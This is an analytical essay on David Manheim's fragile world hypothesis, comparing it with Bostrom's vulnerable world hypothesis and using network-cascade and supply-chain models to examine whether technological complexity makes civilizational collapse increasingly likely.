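# David Manheim's Fragile World Hypothesis: Complexity, Fragility and Systemic Existential Risk

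## What the hypothesis claims and how it extends Bostrom's

The fragile world hypothesis is the claim that, if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause its complete collapse is nearly certain. Fragility means the tendency of a system to lose its function when a component fails or a shock arrives. The claim can be true even if no single invention is dangerous. A farm that relies on satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers produces more than one that relied on a blacksmith and draft animals, but it can also stop working in more ways.

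The hypothesis concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Much of the research on such catastrophes examines one source of danger at a time, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2020, instead examines systemic risk, the risk that the failure of one part spreads and disables a whole system. *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, his shorter draft from December 2018, already contained the main idea and most of the argument. In both versions, Manheim credits the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger with distinguishing two ways humans might destroy themselves. Uncoordinated rivals could hold ever more powerful technology, or complex systems could become more fragile as they grow. Manheim takes up the second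 and presents it as an extension of a hypothesis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers the first.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. His main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and it is a matter of luck that these are hard to produce.

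Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi ...". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems. Actors also have widely differing motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

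He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology makes mass destruction so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual bring it about.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors gain from slightly damaging acts whose combined effect is devastation.
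- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter, and its users cause devastation by accident.

### From the urn to unstable ground

Manheim adds a fifth possibility to these four. The accumulation of white and grey balls may itself make civilization fragile, and collapse then follows by default unless strong forces counteract this.

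Bostrom's urn represents interactions between technologies poorly, because a ball's colour does not depend on the others and drawing one ball does not affect those already drawn. Manheim therefore replaces it with another standard problem, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown. A cautious gambler finds a machine that pays two to one slightly more than half the time and keeps playing it. A bolder gambler keeps trying other machines and may find one that pays fifty to one a quarter of the time, for an average return about twelve times higher, or may find nothing better and lose coins in the search. Because the worst outcome for either gambler is only a poor return, Manheim moves the problem to a landscape where a wrong step can trap or destroy the explorer. The explorer is a robot representing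 civilization, and the rewards it looks for represent new technologies.

In this landscape, Bostrom's black ball is a fatal trap. Giving up technology altogether means standing still and forgoing everything further out. Differential technological development, Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, means fencing off the areas where traps are most likely. The landscape metaphor also allows for a danger that the urn metaphor does not, because the robot can change the ground as it explores. It may dig too deep, or disturb a slope so that the next step sets off an avalanche, even where there was no trap. In the 2018 draft, this danger came from the extent of the exploration, its "total footprint". In the published article, the danger also requires the robot to be incautious, which leaves open the possibility that a careful robot could go on exploring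 safely.

The new metaphor illustrates Manheim's claim but isn't evidence for it. Manheim specifies no payoffs and no rule for how fast the ground weakens, and the gambler's slot machines do not wear out from use. Bostrom knew that the urn was crude, and suggests imagining elastic bands between the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. But his bands link inventions in the order of discovery, while Manheim is concerned with inventions that need one another to keep working. Ćirković's later reply to Bostrom, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look random, when researchers could map possible technologies and locate the black balls before anyone draws them. Such a map would be of limited use against the danger Manheim describes unless it also showed how technologies already in use depend on one another.

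### Two wordings

Manheim stated the hypothesis twice, in a 2018 draft and a 2020 article. Both versions begin with technological development that continues indefinitely and increases systemic fragility. In the draft, fragility rises until "ever-smaller shocks" that would once have caused partial failures are "increasingly likely to cause complete collapse", while the probability that such shocks occur approaches certainty. In the article's version, which omits the ever-smaller shocks, fragility rises until "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty".

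The later wording drops the most testable part of the claim. The draft implies that a disturbance of a given size should do more damage as the decades pass, which could be checked against the record of outages, crop failures and supply shortages. The later wording is easier to defend, since it also covers a world in which only a very large and rare shock would be enough. It is also vaguer, because it is hard to see how a possibility, unlike a probability, could approach certainty, so the reader has to decide what Manheim meant.

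On one reading, he meant the chance that a shock large enough to cause collapse eventually arrives. That chance approaches certainty under very weak assumptions. If the risk in each year is *p*, independent of other years, the chance of at least one such shock in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of collapse is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand, even if fragility never increases. An annual risk that kept falling quickly enough would refute this version. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance of collapse over all future time would be only about 18%.

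On the other reading, the risk within any given period climbs towards certainty. This is a far stronger claim, and it holds only if fragility grows without effective correction. Most of Manheim's supporting argument, about hidden weaknesses and the firms that invest too little in removing them, concerns growth of this kind, so the stronger reading is probably closer to his intention. The topic page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, quotes the 2020 wording and then offers a variant weaker than either reading, in which collapse is avoidable but might deserve as much concern as extinction because rebuilding an advanced society would be so difficult.

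### Whether a fragile world is a vulnerable world

The same page carries a warning not to confuse the fragile world hypothesis with the vulnerable world hypothesis, but Manheim considers them closely related. In the abstract of the 2020 article, he calls fragile worlds a "subclass or example" of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds, and in the introduction he writes that his hypothesis would entail Bostrom's. In the conclusion he says only that the two are compatible. The entailment claim is the one worth testing, since two hypotheses can be compatible and have little to do with each other.

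Bostrom's formal definition refers to a set of capabilities, not to a single fatal invention, so it allows for vulnerability that accumulates. Manheim is right that the definition would still stand if someone proved that no black ball exists. But he goes too far when he treats all four of Bostrom's types as cases of a black ball. Bostrom defines Type-0 and Type-1 by "some technology", but he defines both kinds of Type-2 by a level of technology. Bostrom also counts institutional designs and organizational techniques as technologies, so the practice of cutting spare capacity to save money might itself be a ball.

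Manheim also misstates how severe the outcome must be under Bostrom's hypothesis. He presents the vulnerable world hypothesis as concerning an advance that "will by default lead to extinction". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, summarises it in much the same way, as the idea that intelligent species may wipe themselves out. Bostrom's threshold is far lower. Unless he specifies otherwise, devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts for more than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion. Bostrom notes that this share is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He reserves existential catastrophe for a separate version of the hypothesis, and even that version includes a permanent blighting of humanity's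 potential as well as extinction.

The slip works against Manheim's own case. A complete collapse of the systems that feed and supply billions of people would almost certainly pass Bostrom's ordinary threshold, so a fragile world can count as a vulnerable one. Manheim needs to argue that the collapse would kill everyone or last forever only if he wants to reach the existential version.

The "unless" clause is harder. A civilization could leave the semi-anarchic default condition, with excellent policing and a capable world authority, while its infrastructure remained as fragile as before. In strict logic, "A unless B" means only that A holds if B does not. A civilization that collapses with or without a world authority satisfies this, so the entailment holds. In ordinary speech, the clause also suggests that leaving the condition would remove the danger. Bostrom's purpose depends on that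 suggestion, because he wants to know whether the default condition is dangerous enough to justify drastic steps to leave it. If leaving it did nothing about fragility, a fragile world would meet the literal definition of a vulnerable one but would not support the reforms he has in mind.

Bostrom's typology is looser than his definition. His definition of Type-0 has no clause about the default condition, and he stipulates that in such a case the key actors would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they misjudge the harm. He also writes that policing and governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities, so his scheme allows for some dangers that remain after civilization leaves the default condition. Nielsen observes that Bostrom defines that condition largely by the absence of certain capacities. The capacity to find and repair weaknesses in shared infrastructure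 is not among them, so a civilization could acquire everything on Bostrom's list and still lack it.

Type-2b is the closest match, and Manheim himself draws the parallel with climate change. In both cases, many actors with ordinary motives do things that benefit them, and the damage accumulates without anyone intending it. Bostrom imagines a form of warming in which greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply, which is much how hidden fragility would behave. Carbon dioxide emissions are measurable, though, and a tonne does roughly the same harm whoever emits it. The systemic fragility that a new piece of farm software adds depends on what everyone else has already built, and there is no instrument for measuring it. The accumulated dependencies may also do no damage until a shock arrives.

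How well Manheim's fifth possibility matches Bostrom's Type-2b depends on what people know. If firms know they are adding to a shared danger but continue because the harm falls on others, it is an ordinary Type-2b case. If nobody can see the danger, even perfectly coordinated actors would build the same fragile systems, believing that the benefits outweighed the harms. That is much closer to Type-0, except that the error would be spread over thousands of reasonable decisions.

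*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hazards, the events and processes that directly threaten harm, from vulnerability, the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. It cites Manheim under vulnerability, for the fragility of critical infrastructure and the difficulty of returning to simpler methods. By these definitions, Bostrom's leading example of a vulnerability, an easily made bomb, is a hazard. The two hypotheses can therefore both be true, and the dangers they describe can make each other worse, since a smaller weapon is enough to devastate a more fragile civilization.

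### Remedies

Manheim says he reaches conclusions "strikingly different from, or even exactly contrary to" Bostrom's. Bostrom considers four ways of stabilizing a vulnerable world, and Manheim comments on each.

| Route | Bostrom's view | Manheim's view for fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict technological development | Unpromising as a general policy; sensible for selected dangerous lines of research | Plausibly a large help |
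| Make motives more uniform | Partial protection at best | No help |
| Preventive policing | Necessary against Type-1; mostly unnecessary for "worse global warming" | No help |
| Global governance | Necessary against Type-2a; can make every state do its part in Type-2b | Plausibly a large help |

The contrast with Type-1 is sharp. To stop every would-be bomber, Bostrom contemplates a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, but this would not protect a food supply that depends on a few remote servers. There is much less disagreement over Type-2b. Bostrom had already written that stabilizing "worse global warming" would not require stopping individual acts in advance, because emissions take time to build up and the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards. He also expected little from changing people's motives. He guessed that a private gain of less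 than 1% of annual income might tempt half the world's population into a damaging act, and that doubling the gain people would forgo would avert disaster only in a narrow band of cases.

Manheim's dismissal of motives also needs qualifying. Making motives more uniform would not help, because fragility comes from ordinary commercial aims and doesn't require Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. But changing what firms care about might help, since Manheim concedes elsewhere in the article that they would build sturdier systems if they cared more about systemic risk than their own interests require.

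Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep or regain its function. Governance has a clear role when each firm leaves resilience to the others, because an authority could require it or pay for it. The authority would be less useful against weaknesses that nobody has found, and it could add new ones by imposing a flawed standard on everyone. Bostrom raises a political form of this worry, that a captured world government would be a single point of failure.

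Manheim recommends milder measures than restricting technology. He wants funders to invest explicitly in technologies that promote resilience, examine more closely how other technologies might fail and how that would affect the systems around them, and adopt cheap ways of finding and reducing existing fragility. In the 2018 draft he asked funders only to weigh risks and benefits across the whole range of research, and he added the explicit preference for resilience in the published article. His proposal is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but with a different test for what to slow down. Bostrom would have researchers avoid developing a better method of enriching uranium because someone might misuse it. Under Manheim's test, a harmless and profitable farm management system could also come under scrutiny if farms that adopted it could no longer run without it.

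## How failures spread through dependent systems

Manheim begins his case for rising fragility by comparing old and modern farms. Losing the blacksmith or the draft animals would eventually have stopped work on an old farm, but its inputs were few and some had substitutes. Problems on one farm often didn't affect its neighbours, so a farmer whose horse died could borrow another. A modern farm needs finance, skilled staff and electronics. If the remote servers fail, a corn farm may be unable to run its irrigation, and a dairy farm may lose its records of feed stocks and usual orders. Neighbours can't help much if they use the same servers. Manheim thinks that the risk is probably not yet critical, but that dependence is growing and that farms can lose the ability to use backup systems.

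Besides having more ways to fail, then, a modern farm is more likely to stop at the same time as many others.

### Systems that need every component

Suppose that a system stops if any one of its components fails, and that component *i* fails in a given year with probability *F*ᵢ. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system stops is

1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ)

where the product is the probability that every component survives the year. The result is lower than the sum of the components' failure rates but, as Manheim points out, far higher than their average. An invented failure rate of 1% a year gives these figures:

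| System | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 essential inputs, one supplier each | 9.6% |
| 100 essential inputs, one supplier each | 63% |
| 100 essential inputs, two independent suppliers each | about 1% |
| The same, but a tenth of each supplier's failures share a cause with its backup's | about 10% |

If two independent suppliers each fail in 1% of years, both fail and the input runs out in only 0.01% of years. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both suppliers fail together in about 0.1% of years, which makes the system about ten times as likely to stop. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail at the same time because they all rely on the same thing or share the same flaw.

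The figures depend on the strong assumptions that every input is essential, that no stockpile or quick repair covers a gap, and that different inputs fail independently. Only the last row allows for a link between the failures of a supplier and its backup. Real farms do not stop in 63% of years, so their inputs must be more reliable than this or easier to replace. If each of the 100 inputs failed in only 0.01% of years, the system would fail in about 1% of years even without backups. The formula therefore does not show that fragility grows with complexity, which depends on whether the number of essential parts grows faster than their reliability improves.

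Correlated failures make a single farm stop less often, but they are the main danger to a whole economy. If all 100 of a farm's inputs always failed together, the farm would stop in 1% of years instead of 63%. If a thousand farms each have a 1% chance of stopping in a given year, and their failures are independent, about ten stop in a typical year and the others make up the shortfall. If their only risk is instead a server they all use, none stops in most years, but about once a century all of them do. The average loss is the same, but only the shared server can cause a famine. Manheim accepts that several large independent failures are extremely unlikely to coincide, and that complete collapse therefore requires failures to become larger or more correlated, but the simple formula can't describe such a collapse.

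### Two networks that depend on each other

A cascading failure is a chain in which each failure causes others in the systems that depend on it. For a model of how this happens, Manheim cites the physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), whose *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* appeared in *Nature*. They consider two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the communication nodes that control them. Each station depends on one communication node for control, and that node depends on the station for electricity. The cascade then runs as follows:

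1. A random share of the power stations fails.
2. The communication nodes that depend on those stations fail too.
3. The power network, having lost stations and the links between them, breaks into clusters. Only stations in the giant cluster, which spans the network, go on working.
4. Communication nodes that depend on the newly isolated stations fail. The communication network breaks up in turn, and its isolated nodes take down more stations.
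5. The process repeats until nothing more fails. Either one large cluster remains that holds together in both networks, or only useless fragments are left.

Whether a giant cluster of connected nodes survives depends on *p*, the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and *k*, the average number of links each node has within its own network. A single randomly connected network keeps a giant cluster as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. For two interdependent networks, Buldyrev and colleagues calculate a threshold of 2.4554/*k*. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random before it loses its giant cluster, while the interdependent pair can lose only about 39%.

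The coupled pair also collapses more abruptly. Let *S* be the share of all nodes still working when the cascade ends. For a single network, *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)), where the bracketed term is the chance that a node has a link into the surviving cluster. In the coupled pair, a node needs such a link in both networks, so the term is squared, giving *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))². As damage to a single network increases, its working cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the coupled pair, a small cluster cannot last, because few nodes have links into it in both networks. With four links per node, about 31% of the nodes still work at the threshold, and slightly more damage reduces this to zero.

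Near the threshold, the outcome depends partly on chance. In a preprint with the same title, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) simulated networks of 128,000 nodes with damage just past the critical level. Some runs ended with a large working cluster, while in others both networks disintegrated. The researchers also found that highly connected hubs make a single network sturdier against random failures but make a coupled pair more vulnerable to them, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

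The *Nature* letter illustrates the model with the blackout that affected much of Italy in September 2003, using the real locations of power stations and internet servers. But the researchers paired each server with the nearest station, so the map doesn't record which failure caused which. The model also leaves out batteries and manual controls, and a node always fails when its partner does.

Manheim writes that such analyses show "the same trend" as his simple formula. They show that dependence between two networks makes them less tolerant of random damage, all else being equal, but they don't show a trend over time. By the same equations, a coupled pair with ten links per node can tolerate losing about 75% of its nodes, the same share as a single network with four links per node. Tolerance could therefore stay the same if technological development added links within networks as well as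 dependencies between them.

### Hidden common causes

The best evidence that real systems share hidden weaknesses comes from supply chains. Manheim reports that carmakers had tried to reduce their supply risks by buying metallic paint from various suppliers. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, they discovered that all of those suppliers bought their pigment from it. The shortage did not threaten civilization, since carmakers could sell cars in other colours, but it shows that apparently diverse suppliers can all depend on one factory that the buyer has never heard of.

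Such overlaps seem to be common. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms in which 12% to 13% of the firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. This figure measures how many suppliers share a source, not how many of their failures share a cause, so it isn't directly comparable to the shared tenth in the worked example. Manheim gives no earlier figure, so it isn't evidence that the overlap is growing.

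Systems from different suppliers can still fail from a common cause if they share a design idea. Many modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting to carry them out. Spectre, a group of closely related security flaws, affected all processors that used this general technique, so buying chips from two rival manufacturers was no safer than buying from one. Spectre exposed data but did not stop machines from working. A flaw that did stop them could have been just as widespread.

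This is why an identical backup can add so little protection. A second hard disk of the same model is useful because disks wear out at different times, but a second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first and is likely to fail on the same input. If every failure in the worked example had a cause that also disabled the backup, the second supplier would not help and the system's failure rate would return to 63%.

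Ecosystems have what Manheim calls diverse redundancy. Drawing on the ecologist C. S. Holling, he notes that several species can fill the same niche, so a disease that kills one may spare the others. Engineers usually remove this kind of variety. In software, it is good practice to write one piece of code for each task and use it everywhere. This makes programs easier to maintain and probably reduces the number of bugs, but any bug that remains affects everything that uses the code. Some methods do the opposite, such as having separate teams write different versions of the same program, but Manheim says they are not commonly used.

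Computer networks seem to be a counterexample, since they are very complex yet sturdy. Manheim grants that they are sturdy and attributes this to deliberate design. Early networks built as simple lines or rings were far more prone to failure, so engineers developed structures and protocols that tolerate faults. He argues that a system whose designers did not plan for resilience is unlikely to be resilient. Even planned resilience has limits, because designers prepare for the faults they expect and keep few backups to save money. This is a fair reply, but in making it Manheim concedes that complexity need not bring fragility. Resilience depends on whether designers can foresee the important faults and have reason to pay for protection against them.

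### Related theories of systemic risk

Manheim's argument resembles both older and newer work on systemic risk. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because their parts interact in ways operators do not foresee and a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow focused mainly on individual high-risk technologies, such as nuclear plants, while Manheim applies similar reasoning to the connected systems of a whole civilization.

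Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues' work on synchronous failure is closer in scale to Manheim's hypothesis. Arnscheidt and colleagues summarise it as a theory of how the growing scale of human activity, greater connectivity and declining diversity produce global crises. A crisis may come from stress that builds up slowly and is released suddenly, from several stresses at once, or from a failure that spreads from system to system. The hidden weaknesses Manheim describes resemble the slow build-up, and his chains of dependent systems resemble the spreading failure. The related term polycrisis refers to global crises whose causes have become entangled and which together do more harm than they would separately. It describes crises already under way, while the fragile world hypothesis is a prediction about where continued development leads.

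Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish vulnerability from amplification, the process by which a hazard causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. In March 2021, the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, costing billions of dollars in lost trade. Trade was vulnerable because so much of it depended on one canal, and the spread of delays amplified the harm. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that greater connectedness, less diversity and reliance on advanced technology have all made global catastrophe more likely and potentially more severe. Unlike Manheim, they do not claim that the danger approaches certainty if development continues.

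### Connections that absorb shocks

The main objection to this argument is that connections between systems also protect them. A region with a failed harvest can import food, and a power company with a broken generator can draw on its neighbours. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept this, and illustrate the trade-off with an image from earlier work on complex systems. Tying together a hundred ladders that are leaning against a wall makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

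Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found a similar trade-off in a model based on two connected power grids. A node that exceeds its load limit passes its load to its neighbours, which may then become overloaded too. When the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would spread through more than half of a network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed excess load. Adding more links beyond that raised the chance again. Each new link gave overloads another way in. It also increased the total load the system could carry, which made larger cascades possible across both networks. An operator who adds links to protect one grid may therefore make the combined system's worst failure larger.

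Interdependence may do even less harm in real grids than the model from *Nature* suggests. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared that type of model with three more realistic models of power grids coupled to communication systems. The simple model was safest with no coupling, but in the realistic ones more coupling made the grid less vulnerable, except in the extreme case that Buldyrev and colleagues had assumed, where a communication failure immediately causes a power failure. But for a power grid on its own, a realistic model showed more vulnerability than a simple model of contagion. For Manheim's farms, much depends on whether losing a server stops the irrigation at once or whether somebody can still open the valves by hand.

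Economists have misjudged the balance in both directions. *Globalization and Resilience* (Mishra and Spilimbergo, 2022), an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares the 2008 financial crisis with the pandemic. Before 2008, the consensus was that global finance made the system safer by spreading risk among more investors. But Raghuram Rajan had warned in 2005 of a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", a financial version of the ladder problem. Losses initially estimated at less than $200 billion grew into damage of several trillion.

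Before the pandemic, many economists worried that losing a single input could halt entire production chains that held little stock. World trade fell in early 2020, but by the third quarter it was well above the level projected before the pandemic. Mishra and Spilimbergo suggest that international supply chains may have hidden strengths, since a firm that relies on foreign suppliers is less exposed to trouble at home. They also point to huge government spending and consumers' shift from services to goods. The recovery is weaker evidence that supply chains are sturdy than it first appears, because governments propped up demand.

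The energy shock of 2026 was another test. War in the Middle East disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and briefly pushed Brent crude to nearly $120 a barrel, about two-thirds above its pre-war price. Yet by September, according to the World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient*, forecasts of global growth for 2026 had fallen by only 0.1 percentage point since January, although inflation forecasts had risen by 0.8 points. In October the IMF expected growth of 3.1% despite oil above $100 a barrel (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The IMF counts the war among a series of shocks in less than seven years, including the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and new trade barriers, and concludes that the world economy "has held up" (quoted in Roberts 2026, *Resilient?*).

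This counts against the 2018 wording of the hypothesis, in which ever-smaller shocks become enough to cause complete collapse. The World Bank's economists note that such oil shocks used to bring steep downturns. The IMF attributes the milder effect this time partly to economies using less energy per unit of output than in earlier decades, according to Hou (2026) in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. So in at least one critical system, dependence on a vital input has fallen as technology has advanced.

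However, the good aggregate figures leave out a lot of damage. The World Bank's *The unequal costs of a global trade disruption* found that a disruption in the strait can sharply reduce workers' real incomes, and that the effects vary widely between countries and households. The good figures were also partly due to luck. The Irish Times' *Global economy is coping with a multitude of challenges* (2026) describes the boom in AI investment as a very large piece of macroeconomic luck, and such a boom can offset lost growth without making energy supplies less fragile. AsiaOne's *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy* (2026) reported that in June the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warned that some economies would fall into recession if the disruption lasted into the following year.

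These shocks were all far too small to test what happens when the suppliers, routes and governments that normally compensate for a failure fail together. According to Hou, the IMF credits rerouted shipping, flexible supply, government support and the use of stockpiles with containing the damage. Until countries rebuild those stockpiles, a second shock of the same size could do more harm than the first.

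## Why fragility might grow and become irreversible

The shocks of the past few years tested the current world economy, but the fragile world hypothesis is about its future. Supporting the hypothesis therefore requires reasons to expect that fragility will keep growing and that nobody will correct it in time.

### What has to stay true

Manheim names three assumptions and accepts that his hypothesis fails if any of them is false.

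Manheim first assumes that new technology will keep trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as farming, transport or communication. Some technology, such as fault-tolerant distributed computing, arguably improves both. Manheim thinks most new technologies sacrifice resilience, but he supports this with examples, such as smartphones that owners replace rather than repair, and not with measurements. The falling energy use that softened the 2026 oil shock is a trend in the other direction, but it doesn't refute the assumption, which requires only one critical system to keep getting more fragile. If only one system becomes fragile, however, its failure has to bring down all the others to cause a complete collapse.

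Manheim also assumes that economic growth will not leave a large surplus to spend on robustness. The opposite case is Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", a future in which resources grow so much faster than demand that robustness becomes easy to afford. He contrasts this with a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson, in which simulated human minds multiply and compete until any surplus is gone.

The remaining assumption, which Manheim considers particularly critical, is that some fragility stays hidden. If engineers could easily find every weakness, they could add a specific backup for each one, which would cost less than making everything sturdier. So far they can't. Serious security flaws in software, for example, sometimes last for years and through many versions. In the 2018 draft, Manheim suggested that computer simulation might change this.

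Manheim probably overstates how much depends on hidden fragility. A weakness that everyone can see may also persist if the firm that could remove it wouldn't profit from doing so.

### Who pays for resilience

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $2 million a year and cuts its yearly risk of failure from 1% to 0.5%. If the firm fails, it loses $100 million, and the businesses and households that depend on it lose another $900 million. The safeguard would save the firm an average of $0.5 million a year, so the firm doesn't buy it, even though it would save society as a whole an average of $5 million a year.

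This is why Manheim calls systemic resilience a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Making the firm liable for the other $900 million would help only if it could pay. If the firm is worth $100 million, it goes bankrupt with or without that liability, because its "downside [is] limited to its own existence". Its customers could pay for the safeguard together, but if there are thousands of them, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

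The argument shows that firms invest too little in resilience, but not that fragility grows. Greater dependence would widen the gap between what a safeguard is worth to society and what it is worth to the firm. If the losses to others rose from $900 million to $9.9 billion, the safeguard would be worth $50 million a year to society but still only $0.5 million to the firm. Cheaper safeguards would reduce underinvestment, since the firm would buy this one out of self-interest once its price fell below $0.5 million.

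Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modelled what such private choices do to a whole supply network. Each firm needs *m* essential inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. A supplier delivers if it is working itself, which has probability *r*, and if the link to it holds, which has probability *x*. A firm gets an input unless all *n* suppliers let it down, and it works only if it gets every input. In a long supply chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so the share of firms that work must satisfy

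*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

With two inputs and two suppliers for each, this has a solution above zero only if links hold at least 84% of the time. At that threshold, 79% of firms work. If the links become slightly less reliable, production collapses completely. Elliott and colleagues call this a precipice, and its position depends on the number of inputs and suppliers:

| Essential inputs | Suppliers for each | Link reliability at the precipice | Share of firms working there |
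|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 79% |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 79% |

Firms in the model can pay to make their links more reliable. Elliott and colleagues prove that, over a whole range of costs and productivity, firms invest just enough to put the network on the precipice. A planner who cared about total output would never stop there, because a little more investment would bring a huge return. An individual firm gains much less from investing, since it can depend on its suppliers being reliable. The resulting network copes well with a fire or a strike at a single firm, so it looks sturdy, but a tiny shock that weakens all links at once, such as a credit squeeze or a growing backlog in the commercial courts, is enough to make production collapse.

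This result supports Manheim's claim that private incentives leave shared systems too fragile. It also comes close to the "ever-smaller shocks" he described in 2018. It gives less support to the idea that fragility grows over time, because sufficiently productive networks settle safely above the precipice. As the table shows, a third input makes the precipice harder to avoid, but a third supplier for every input more than makes up for it. Development would therefore increase fragility only if complexity grew faster than productivity and the number of suppliers per input. The model also describes only the short run. Firms cannot adjust their investments during the shock, and the model does not show whether they could rebuild afterwards.

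### From fragile systems to global collapse

Manheim accepts that fragile systems alone do not imply a global collapse, and he adds three preconditions:

1. Technology enables or requires complex systems that people cannot replace with simpler ones, because other technologies depend on them or because no simpler alternative is available.
2. Failures are so rare that systems become far too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs.
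3. Failures set off chain reactions, or affect many systems at once because all of them rely on a single point of failure.

Manheim acknowledges that this argument is a "confluence of uncertain claims". If its three assumptions and three preconditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 26%. They are probably not independent, because hidden weaknesses are also the ones that seldom cause failures, and this would make the combined chance higher.

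Manheim includes rare failures as a precondition because failures reveal weaknesses and lead people to pay for repairs. Firms have reason to prevent the small failures that harm them, but not to remove the whole systemic risk. Complexity can then build up for longer between failures, a problem that the 2018 draft calls "Complexity Overhang".

Suppose every failure leads to a review that removes all the hidden dependencies added since the previous failure. If failures come every 50 years instead of every five, ten times as many dependencies build up between them. If damage is proportional to the number of dependencies, each failure is ten times as bad and the average yearly damage stays the same. If damage rises with the square of that number, each failure is a hundred times as bad and the yearly average is ten times higher. Rarer failures are therefore worse overall only if damage grows faster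 than the number of dependencies, or if there is a level of damage from which civilization can't recover.

Institutions can learn without waiting for disasters. Airlines investigate near misses, regulators put banks through stress tests, and some software companies switch off their own servers to see what breaks. Such learning works best inside a single organisation or a closely regulated industry. No carmaker could have learned from a near miss at the Japanese pigment factory, because none knew they depended on it.

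Some historical evidence supports Manheim's argument. Florian Jehn's review *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Existential Crunch, 2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues of human populations over the past 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates from archaeological remains to estimate when populations fell and how long they took to return to their long-term trend. Societies that had suffered more frequent declines tended to recover faster. Jehn infers that modern civilization, which has little experience of such declines, might recover slowly. However, the study measured the speed of recovery, so it doesn't show that rare failures are larger. Findings about prehistoric societies also may not apply to modern systems such as electricity grids.

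### Path dependence

Path dependence means that earlier choices make it hard or impossible to return to older alternatives. Manheim says that farm owners discard old equipment, and that techniques disappear when older workers leave. Even software, which hardly depends on either, can be difficult to bring back. An old program may not run on a new operating system except through an emulator, which depends on the new system. The old operating system may lack drivers for modern hardware, and the old hardware is hard to make because manufacturers scrapped the production lines long ago.

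The 2018 draft includes a thought experiment about a network that nobody can restart. One protocol transmits data and relies on a second to find routes, but the second can only be set up using the first. This causes no trouble while the network is running, because engineers first set it up with older versions that did not depend on each other. After a complete shutdown, every site would need a copy of an older version, but the network that would normally deliver it would be down. Engineers could mail copies on disks if the postal and telephone services did not depend on the same network. Manheim adds that it is not obvious to him that the real international communications network is free of this problem.

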